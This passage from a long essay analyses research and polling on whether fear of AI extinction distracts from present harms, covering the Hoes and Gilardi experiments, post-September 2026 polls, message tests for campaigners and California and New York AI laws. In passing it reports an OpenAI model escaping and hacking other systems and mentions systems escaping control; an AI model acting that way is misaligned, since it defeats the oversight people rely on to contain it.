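| Second | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
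| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. If none of the effects were real, three or four hypotheses would still pass that test by luck. Only the first row is significant after adjustment for the number of tests. That result is evidence against distraction, because people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm.

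Six of the seven changes are positive, but five of those six could easily be due to chance. The table is therefore weak evidence that worries about AI rise together, and somewhat better evidence that worry about one risk does not reduce worry about the other.

The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value missed the usual significance threshold by 0.001, but that is no reason to treat the effect as zero. Relative to the length of the scale, the drop is about as large as the rise in the first row.

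One explanation is contrast. Respondents rated how significant an outcome would be if it happened, and biased hiring software may seem less significant to people who have just read about the end of humanity. This would resemble the deliberate ranking people may do in an emergency. Critics of the superintelligence frame could reasonably call this effect distraction, since they complain that extinction makes everything else seem minor.

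But a larger third experiment did not repeat this result and instead found a rise of 0.11 points. Judging from its p-value, the true effect among those participants was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. The simple average of the second and third experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The third experiment was not an exact repeat, because half the participants in the second were British and everyone in the third was American. If the headlines affected only the British participants, the third experiment could not have detected the effect.

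### What the experiments leave open

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people "are much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes. The study's three main questions don't quite show that, because none of them measured worry. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, which is unsurprising because some immediate harms have already happened, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

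The difference also matters for the finite pool of worry, because Weber's idea concerned emotion and the experiments mostly measured beliefs. A reader could still believe that AI will take jobs but stop thinking about it. The pandemic studies suggest that attention is more likely than worry to run short, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how participants' attention shifted in the following days.

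The experiments were also short. Reading five headlines is very different from weeks of coverage in which friends, colleagues and celebrities all bring up the subject. The control group in the first experiment read nothing, so some of the effect might have come from reading anything about AI.

The experiment's date is another problem. In early 2024, most warnings of extinction had no deadline, and readers could treat them as speculation about a remote future. A warning of extinction by 2030 might affect people differently. A student who believes it could reasonably stop caring whether AI will have taken over entry-level accounting by 2035, or might care more after learning that the technology is moving faster than expected. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the warnings of September 2026.

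Hoes and Gilardi also did not discuss the reverse effect, whether headlines about immediate harms make people less concerned about extinction. Their data, which are public, would allow a test, because the people who read about immediate harms also rated existential ones. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post about the study, pointed out that there is no strong reason to expect the effect to be the same in both directions.

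Some people who fear superintelligence think that attention to present harms distracts from it. Another commenter recalled Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that small modern issues had "derailed" the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Each camp therefore accuses the other of causing a distraction, and researchers have carefully tested only one of these accusations.

### The polls after September's warnings

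Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read about extinction, but in September 2026 the news exposed nearly everybody to the subject, much as the pandemic had exposed everybody to a new worry. If people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, polls since then should show concern about everyday harms falling.

The available polls differ too much in wording to be compared directly. In March 2026, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. In late May and early June, 27 percent of voters in another poll thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. After the warnings, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) put the share who saw such a risk at about two-thirds. At the end of September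 it was 73 percent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The higher figures in the later polls are not good evidence that fear soared, because it is easier to be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", as Quinnipiac put it, than to call extinction likely.

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by repeating a question in the same words. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported the answers up to March. Trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) include the same question about education. Gallup (2026) has repeated a question about jobs, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers about extinction from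 2023 and 2026.

| Repeated question | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | Quinnipiac | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
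| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

The first row is the best test because Quinnipiac asked the question before and after the September warnings. A large drop in concern about everyday harms should have shown up there. The share expecting more harm than good moved by two points, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed".

Expectations of harm in daily life rose by 11 points in the year before March and then stopped rising. A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could still argue that expectations would have kept rising if Coxon and others had not changed the subject. The poll can't exclude that, but something else could have stopped the rise, and many of the people most easily persuaded had presumably been persuaded already.

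The other rows cover longer periods and show worry about extinction and worry about ordinary harms growing over roughly the same years. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also report rising concern about AI in general and about job losses, based on a June survey. Worry about one risk may have spread to the other, or each may have grown for its own reasons as AI became more capable and more people encountered it at work. Either way, the increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, unless they have compensated by worrying less about something unrelated.

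People who fear AI also seem more likely to fear other things. In an earlier YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons, an alien invasion and AI, one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 17 percent were concerned about none. Some people evidently have a greater capacity for worry than others. Worry that AI would end humanity was most common among the people who used it most, at 63 percent, compared with 37 percent among those who never used it. Using chatbots every day does not seem to make people dismiss the risk of extinction, although people who were already interested in AI may have both used it more and read more about its dangers.

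### When a question forces a choice

The wording of a poll question can affect whether two worries appear to compete. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Human misuse was chosen by 52 percent and autonomous agents by 33 percent. The result can help someone decide which risk to mention first, but it doesn't show that most people dismiss autonomous AI, because respondents had to pick one. Nor does it show that they prefer the present-harms frame. Human misuse would include a terrorist using AI to make a virus, and a present harm such as Adam Raine's death fits neither answer well, because nobody set out to harm him.

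A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC let people rate more than one concern as important. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both figures were exactly 80 percent, at least 60 percent must have given both answers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

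Such questions have the opposite weakness, because respondents can call every goal important. Respondents did distinguish a little between goals, and only about half said that promoting innovation was highly important. But they did not have to say which goal the government should pursue if it had time for only one.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a similar mix of views in mid-September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also concerned about jobs and hopeful about scientific advances, and they wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

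A person can worry about AI but think it matters little compared with prices or crime. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. Though 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2 percent thought it likely and included AI. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to call AI a top issue.

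Worry differs from salience because voters can worry about many issues but list only two, so adding AI means dropping another issue, such as inflation. In the spring of 2026, extinction wasn't displacing present harms from that list, because few voters listed AI at all. The warnings may have changed that by the autumn, but none of the later polls described here asked voters to rank AI against other issues.

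A more convincing test would follow the same people over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed a panel of Americans about AI in February and March, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. The second round ended on July 19, seven weeks before Coxon resigned. A third round with the same people could show whether those who became more afraid of extinction became less concerned about other harms. National averages can't show this, because opposite changes in two groups may cancel out.

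### A new gap between the parties

YouGov found in 2023 that conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 liberals were ahead by 17 points, entirely because more liberals had become worried.

Other polls also show that the parties now differ, but they asked different questions, so they can't be used to date the split exactly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue". In March 2026, YouGov found Democrats nine points more concerned than Republicans that a technology would end humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that by late September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. AP and NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats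 and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

President Trump's position seems a likelier cause of the partisan split than news coverage, because right-leaning American outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones until late 2024. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, saying China would gain an advantage, and voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Democrats may also have come to distrust AI companies as those companies grew closer to the administration.

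The split between liberals and conservatives provides another rough test of the finite pool idea. Liberals became much more afraid of extinction and conservatives did not, so if the idea is right, liberals should now be less concerned than before about AI's other harms. There is no obvious sign that they are. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimize AI's environmental harm, and most people in both parties wanted it to protect workers. But Democrats already cared more about the environment before ChatGPT came out, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fear of extinction affected their other concerns.

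For campaigners, the partisan gap may matter more than any trade-off between worries. If fear of extinction becomes associated with Democrats, Republicans may discount it for that reason alone. So far, Democrats and Republicans disagree about how serious the risks are and how fast AI should be developed, but majorities of both still want the government to keep AI under human control.

Britain may be following part of this pattern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared the same week as the September warnings.

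### Money, meetings and coalitions

Institutions could neglect present harms even if people are as worried about them as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Funding is the easiest evidence to check, and some prominent organizations working on present harms received larger grants in 2023 than before. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation also gave Timnit Gebru's research institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. That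 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

These grants make it very unlikely that the warnings of 2023 caused a collapse in funding, but donors might have given more without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide, so the August grants may reflect what donors cared about before the extinction statement.

The best-known critics of the superintelligence frame also gained an audience while extinction was in the news. In the spring of 2023, Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, both gained Twitter followers unusually fast, probably because reporters who quote a warning want someone to dispute it. The publicity may have had a drawback as well as a benefit, because critics who get attention by disputing talk of extinction use some of it to discuss extinction instead of welfare software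 or warehouse workers.

The evidence that worry about catastrophe distracts from present harms is strongest for meetings. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four discussions about risk were related to catastrophe or loss of control. The fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle these problems. If they did handle them, the people affected by biased software lost little from the summit's focus. But a minister who came to learn about AI would have heard mostly about catastrophe.

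Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent skeptic of claims about superintelligence, used to believe the distraction argument but has publicly said that he was wrong. He distinguishes a version about individuals' opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from one about the coalitions that lobby for laws, and he thinks both have failed. Since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, he has seen many cases in which people working on AI safety and AI ethics benefited from each other's efforts, even though the two groups were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

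Mowshowitz, who quotes Narayanan, goes further and argues that worries about AI are usually complements (one increases the other) rather than substitutes (one replaces the other). He reasons that people who hear about a new way in which AI is frightening are unlikely to decide that its other dangers are less frightening. He thought Hoes and Gilardi's study "rather definitive" and wrote that headlines about extinction seemed clearly to increase concern about immediate risks. That is too strong, because the increase was significant in only one of the three experiments after adjustment.

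Mowshowitz thinks that in institutions, concerns about AI ethics hinder warnings about extinction, rather than the reverse. He believes these concerns have made "safety" such an unwelcome word in the Trump administration that officials won't listen to such warnings until someone explains the difference. If he is right, one cause suffers because listeners confuse it with another that they dislike, a kind of distraction that neither a finite pool of worry nor a finite pool of attention predicts. His only evidence is his impression of Washington, but liberals' new lead in YouGov's figures suggests that such confusion could become more harmful.

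People who spend a lot of time on AI risk seem less divided between present and future dangers than the public argument suggests. *From paperclips to bombs* analyzed posts on LessWrong, a forum where many members have worried about superintelligence for years. The discussion shifted toward more tangible risks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most people who posted wrote about the whole range of dangers, so the change did not come from one camp replacing another. If talk of superintelligence crowded out other concerns, LessWrong is one of the first places where that should have happened.

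Mowshowitz accepts that the two concerns sometimes conflict. Political debates have limited room, and critics who hear five arguments often answer the weakest and ignore the rest, so adding a worry can weaken a case. Limited budgets also force a choice, because some fixes for today's models won't work on more capable ones. A company might, for example, assign its engineers to stop a chatbot from repeating slurs instead of studying whether its successor will obey instructions. He sees sharper conflicts among the catastrophic risks. People who most fear that a government or company will use AI to seize power tend to want AI to be widely available, but that would make it harder to stop a system that escapes control.

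One of his commenters thought that halting the development of more powerful AI would also limit many present harms, or at least give people time to deal with them, but that fixing a present harm, such as racial bias in a model, might only make people more comfortable about building the next one. The first claim is doubtful, because a halt would not change the products already on the market. The second describes how worry about one risk could hurt the effort against the other without anyone worrying less. A company that has fixed its most embarrassing faults can present itself as responsible, and legislators may then see less reason to ask what it is training next.

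## Which messages about AI risk move people

If worry about one AI risk doesn't reduce worry about the others, campaigners can start with the risk most likely to make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that AI could cause human extinction, but in November 2025 they advised campaigners to start with jobs, children and relationships.

Most people already favor strict rules for AI, but in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The researchers argue that when voters care so little about a subject, lobbyists and officials decide what happens, so campaigners need to make AI matter more to voters more than they need to change anyone's opinion.

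A campaign could do that by starting from worries people already have. In the same survey, from June 2025, few people thought of AI as a major problem in itself, but 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that people saw AI as one of several things making their lives more pressured and less stable.

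### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues rely on four ideas from psychology: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, respond best to information about themselves, and judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these ideas explain how people react to warnings about AI.

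The first idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their own death cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the reminder. On this view, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then drives them away. Psychologists have tested the theory since the 1980s, but several laboratories tried to reproduce one of its classic results in a large project called Many Labs 4 and could not. The theory also fits the search data badly, because the stories that led people to search for information about AI regulation were about teenagers who had died, a subject that strongly reminds parents of mortality.

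The evidence on exponential growth is firmer. If an AI system's ability doubled every three months, it would be 16 times as great after one year and 256 times as great after two. Most people guess far too low in such cases, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. But the bias matters mainly when people have to work out for themselves how fast AI will improve, and a campaigner can simply give them a date, as Coxon did.

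Psychologists have also found good evidence for the other two ideas, but it concerns what people remember and how common they think something is. It doesn't show that people will sign a petition about a danger because it resembles their own lives. Travis M. surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 for *What concerns people about AI?* and found that 43 percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4 percent were more concerned about the effects on themselves.

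Thinking about their own lives may even make people like AI more. In the same month, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 Americans whether they agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about. Of those who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed, compared with 31 percent and 39 percent of those who had also considered society. The survey didn't assign people to think one way or the other, so the comparison can't show that a personal message would backfire. Still, a campaigner who asks people what AI means for them may hear that they find ChatGPT useful.

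The personal approach also poorly suits one of the two audiences that Trippenbach and colleagues most want to reach, the "World Guardians", whom they estimate at 31 million people in the five countries. World Guardians vote, sign petitions and follow the news. They think their own jobs are fairly safe from AI but are almost twice as likely as other people to worry that it will make life harder for future generations.

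The researchers discuss an obvious counterexample to their theory, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war, a danger that could have ended civilization. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The distinction is fair, but it implies that a warning of extinction can work once people have something to picture, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

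### A test of 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, a person saw each message three or four times.

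This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff, short for "maximum difference". It is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to all of them. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Subject of the message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Most minus least |
|---|---|---|---|
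| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

The extinction message comes last here, but the table doesn't show how many people each message would move to act. The ranking could be the same whether all four messages persuaded all 100 people to write to a politician or none persuaded anyone. A message's score also depends on the other messages in the comparison. If the researchers replaced the message about jobs with one about a trivial problem, most people would pick the new message as least compelling, and extinction's score would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about extinction.

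In the real test, messages about jobs did best and those about children came second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so wording is less of a risk for campaigners who choose that subject. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

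The ranking mixes present harms and future catastrophes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, apparently better than those about inequality and mental health, even though AI has not yet helped anyone kill millions of people with a weapon, while inequality and mental illness are already widespread. People may care more about whether they can picture a danger than about when it will arrive, which would also help explain the effect of *The Day After*.

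The wording of a single message could change a theme's score considerably. One message about mental health, in which someone described an AI therapist that had made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from zero. A better sentence about extinction might similarly have raised that theme's score, although the researchers found that subject generally mattered more than style.

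The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political matter. They often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may therefore respond by signing up for a course rather than supporting political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues also did not test misinformation or scams as themes, and jobs might not have won if they had. When Travis M. asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI one at a time, misinformation came first, scams second, surveillance and control by authoritarian governments third, jobs fourth, and superintelligence thirteenth.

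Relationships with AI came fifteenth, which counts against a strategy that recommends them as a subject. People may worry more about these relationships when children are involved. Travis M. described adults who had fallen in love with chatbots, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues found that 69 percent of parents worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI. A campaign about lonely adults would probably do much worse than one about teenagers.

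Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who chose their strategy before testing it. But they want governments to prevent human extinction, so they would presumably have been glad to find that the public responds to warnings about it.

A later British trial gives their result some support. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, measuring their willingness to act on each of several AI harms after reading about them. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. Unlike the MaxDiff scores, this result does not depend on people choosing between messages. The article also reports that PauseAI, which campaigns about extinction, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

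All of this happened before September 2026. A one-line survey message could not convey much of what made Coxon's warning newsworthy, but repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether that month's events have made extinction a more compelling message.

### Telling people that the danger is near

If people are unmoved by extinction because it seems far off, predicting an earlier date should worry them more. Psychologists use "psychological distance" to mean how far away a danger feels in time, place, likelihood or resemblance to one's own life. According to construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail, which is one reason to expect a near danger to worry them more.

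In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of forecast dates in an experiment with 2,440 American adults (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in professions from software engineering to nursing. One group read that it would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group read no forecast.

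People who read a forecast of two years were generally no more concerned about losing jobs to AI than people who read a forecast of 36 years, and no more supportive of limiting automation, paying for retraining or giving everyone a basic income. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading any forecast raised concern but did not change which policies people supported.

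UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the three dates, only 2060 significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found that date more believable. If so, an earlier date can make a danger feel nearer but less likely, and the two effects may cancel out. A campaigner who uses an earlier date would then also have to convince people that it is realistic.

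Menon and Zhang did not test whether their participants trusted the forecasts. In March 2024, participants had good reasons to doubt that AI would be replacing nurses within two years. An early date might have more effect when it comes from people who build the systems, as one did in September 2026, but nobody has repeated the experiment to test this.

Even if a campaigner makes a danger feel close, people may not want the government to do anything about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied separately whether making a problem feel close also makes people want government action, using two subjects unrelated to AI risk. They built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a distant problem happens to them. In one experiment, people wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government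 had cut training grants. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily routine.

The researchers compared these people with others who read a story by an expert on the same subject. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. A difference of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 64 percent of it.

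| Subject | How close the problem felt | Support for policies to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people in the experiment) | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Satellite security (894 people in the experiment) | +0.38 | +0.54 |

Writing the story made both problems feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it increased support for satellite security about three times as much as support for science funding. Part of the gap may come from the longer and more sensitive set of questions the researchers used in the second experiment, on satellite security. They had also expected a larger effect there because satellite security is less politically divisive. In the first experiment, support for science funding rose by 0.32 among people who had known little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest.

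In 2023, few people had thought about AI risk and the parties did not disagree about it, so it probably resembled satellite security. It has since become more like science funding. A campaign that makes AI's dangers feel personal may now win less support for new laws than it would have three years ago.

### Longer arguments and willing listeners

The argument that superintelligence could kill everyone has several steps, and a single sentence in a survey is too short to explain them. Soares had an hour to explain the argument at Harvard on March 11, 2026, and he changed some minds. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. One of Kestin's objections was that language models might understand human values better because they learned from human writing.

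*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming nobody did much to restrain AI companies. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. A third raised their estimate, 7 percent lowered it and the rest did not change it.

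The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, but the difference between newcomers and people who already knew a great deal resembles the one Ashkinaze and colleagues found for science funding.

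The audience at this evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was already sympathetic. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they should agree with him. Soares also helped write up the results. The survey is reasonable evidence that interested people can follow the argument and take it seriously, but it is weak evidence about people who would never have come.

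Adding detail doesn't seem to be enough to make people more concerned. Travis M. gave half the participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and the other half a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence presented a scenario with a billion cooperating machines and closed with the possible end of all life on earth. Across all 16 concerns, people who read the longer versions were only 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

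In another experiment, in May 2024, a short article written as a news story had a much clearer effect. Some Americans read the article, about 400 words on the harm AI could do to jobs, health care, public safety and education, while others read only a definition of AI. Those who read the article rated AI's likely effects on these areas 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale. Their support for government regulation was only 0.21 points higher.

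These two results are compatible, because the experiments made different comparisons. Everyone in the survey by Travis M. read at least a sentence about each danger, while the control group in the other experiment read about no danger. People may respond mostly to the first mention of a danger and little to further detail. That would also fit the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which a few headlines had an effect. Soares may have moved people more than the long descriptions did because he could answer objections, or because his listeners wanted to hear him.

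### From opinion to action

Campaigners want people to act, but most of these studies only asked for opinions. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also gave people real petitions to sign. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and make work worse, and who promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read none.

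The warning about jobs raised the share of people who said politicians should intervene by about seven percentage points, from 64 percent in the control group. But it had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share who said they would sign by three percentage points or slightly more. When the researchers questioned some of the same people again about two months later, none of the statements still affected which policies they supported.

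Jobs came first in the MaxDiff test a year later, but this finding is a reason to read that result cautiously. People can find a message compelling, and even change their view of what the government should do, without becoming more willing to help make it happen.

About 43 percent of respondents said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3 percent did. The placement of the link may explain part of the gap. The polling company required the researchers to put it at the very end of the survey, when people were probably ready to stop. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose a balanced petition that supported both AI and protection for workers, and 36 percent chose the pessimistic one.

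The researchers could not match signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so they could only measure the statements' effect on intentions. They also did not test a statement about extinction, and extinction was the only danger in the statement ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign. Neither case therefore shows which danger is more likely to lead concerned people to act.

The claim that everyday harms *mobilize* people better than extinction is so far based mainly on what people say they would do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured what people did. Participants talked with a language model and could then sign a real petition in a window that opened inside the survey. They also decided whether 25 pence should go to the organization behind the petition, to another charity or to neither. A better test of the claim would use the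 same setup but randomly assign people messages about jobs, children or extinction and count the signatures for each.

### Whether leading with jobs is a bait and switch

The everyday-harms strategy could create distrust even if it works. If a campaigner whose main worry is extinction asks a parent to sign a petition about chatbots, then counts the signature as support for restraining superintelligence, the parent could reasonably feel used. Opponents could also use the strategy to discredit the whole campaign by telling people that its organizers never really cared about their jobs or their children.

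Trippenbach and colleagues offer an answer to the "bait and switch" charge, though they don't use the phrase. They argue that the same laws would often help with both dangers. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before a model's release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against a more dangerous model. They compare this to environmental politics, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually merged into one cause. People who joined that cause because of smog were not deceived just because their allies also wanted to protect birds.

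This is a good answer when the law would help the people whose story the campaign tells. Testing ChatGPT more thoroughly before its release might have protected Adam Raine, so a campaigner can honestly ask for such testing in his name, even if it might also prevent other harms. Using his death to demand a limit on the computing power used for training, even a wise one, would be different, because the limit would not have helped him.

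People also need a fair chance to find out what they are supporting. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy openly, under their own names, but few people who sign a petition will have read the organizers' strategy papers. An organization could largely answer this objection by stating its wider aims on the petition itself.

One of their reasons for the strategy is harder to defend. They suggest in a footnote that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the risk of extinction. This is probably false, since newcomers at Harvard engaged readily with the argument and Coxon's warning reached well beyond the people who usually follow AI. If it were true, campaigners could not get these people's informed support for preventing extinction, and would have to manage them instead of persuading them.

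Campaigners may be able to open with familiar problems and still be fully honest about the larger risks. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to messages about AI. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favor of safety rules appealed to all of them. The story began with current problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moved to OpenAI's model escaping and hacking others, and ended with possible catastrophes.

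Listeners hear about the catastrophe in the same sitting, so nobody is recruited under false pretenses. The model's escape also connects the two dangers, because it has already happened and suggests what a more capable system could do. But a focus group can't show how many people would act on the story, or whether it would work as well if told in a different order.

Trippenbach and colleagues see a practical danger in their own approach. Public anger about everyday harms may fade once companies add parental controls or governments set age limits, before anyone has passed broader rules. A parent who signed a petition because of Adam Raine might reasonably consider the matter settled when ChatGPT begins checking users' ages. To keep that parent's support, the campaigner would then have to start the conversation about superintelligence that the strategy had put off.

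## Which laws each way of describing the risk has produced

In 2025, California and New York each enacted laws reflecting both ways of describing AI risk, which offers a small test of whether the two compete for lawmakers' time. If they do, progress on one kind of law should come at the expense of the other. For example, a legislature might lose interest in AI after passing a chatbot law.

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, testified for the bill at several hearings, according to a press release from the California Senate. The bill was meant to address "emotional manipulation risks", according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers the most capable models, known in the industry as frontier models, two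 weeks before SB 243. It requires the largest developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents to the state.

New York acted in the opposite order, regulating companion chatbots first. Its chatbot law came before California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Governor Kathy Hochul then signed the RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, in December 2025.

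| Measure | Main concern | Date | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion-chatbot law | Present harms | Spring 2025 | Requires disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users | In force |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Frontier models | August 2025 | Require developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
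| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | September 2025 | Requires safety plans and incident reports | In force |
| California's SB 243 | Present harms | October 2025 | Requires disclosure, a suicide protocol and protections for minors | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier models | December 2025 | Requires safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
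| California's new child-safety laws | Present harms | September 10, 2026 | Limit chatbot sessions, among other things | Signed |
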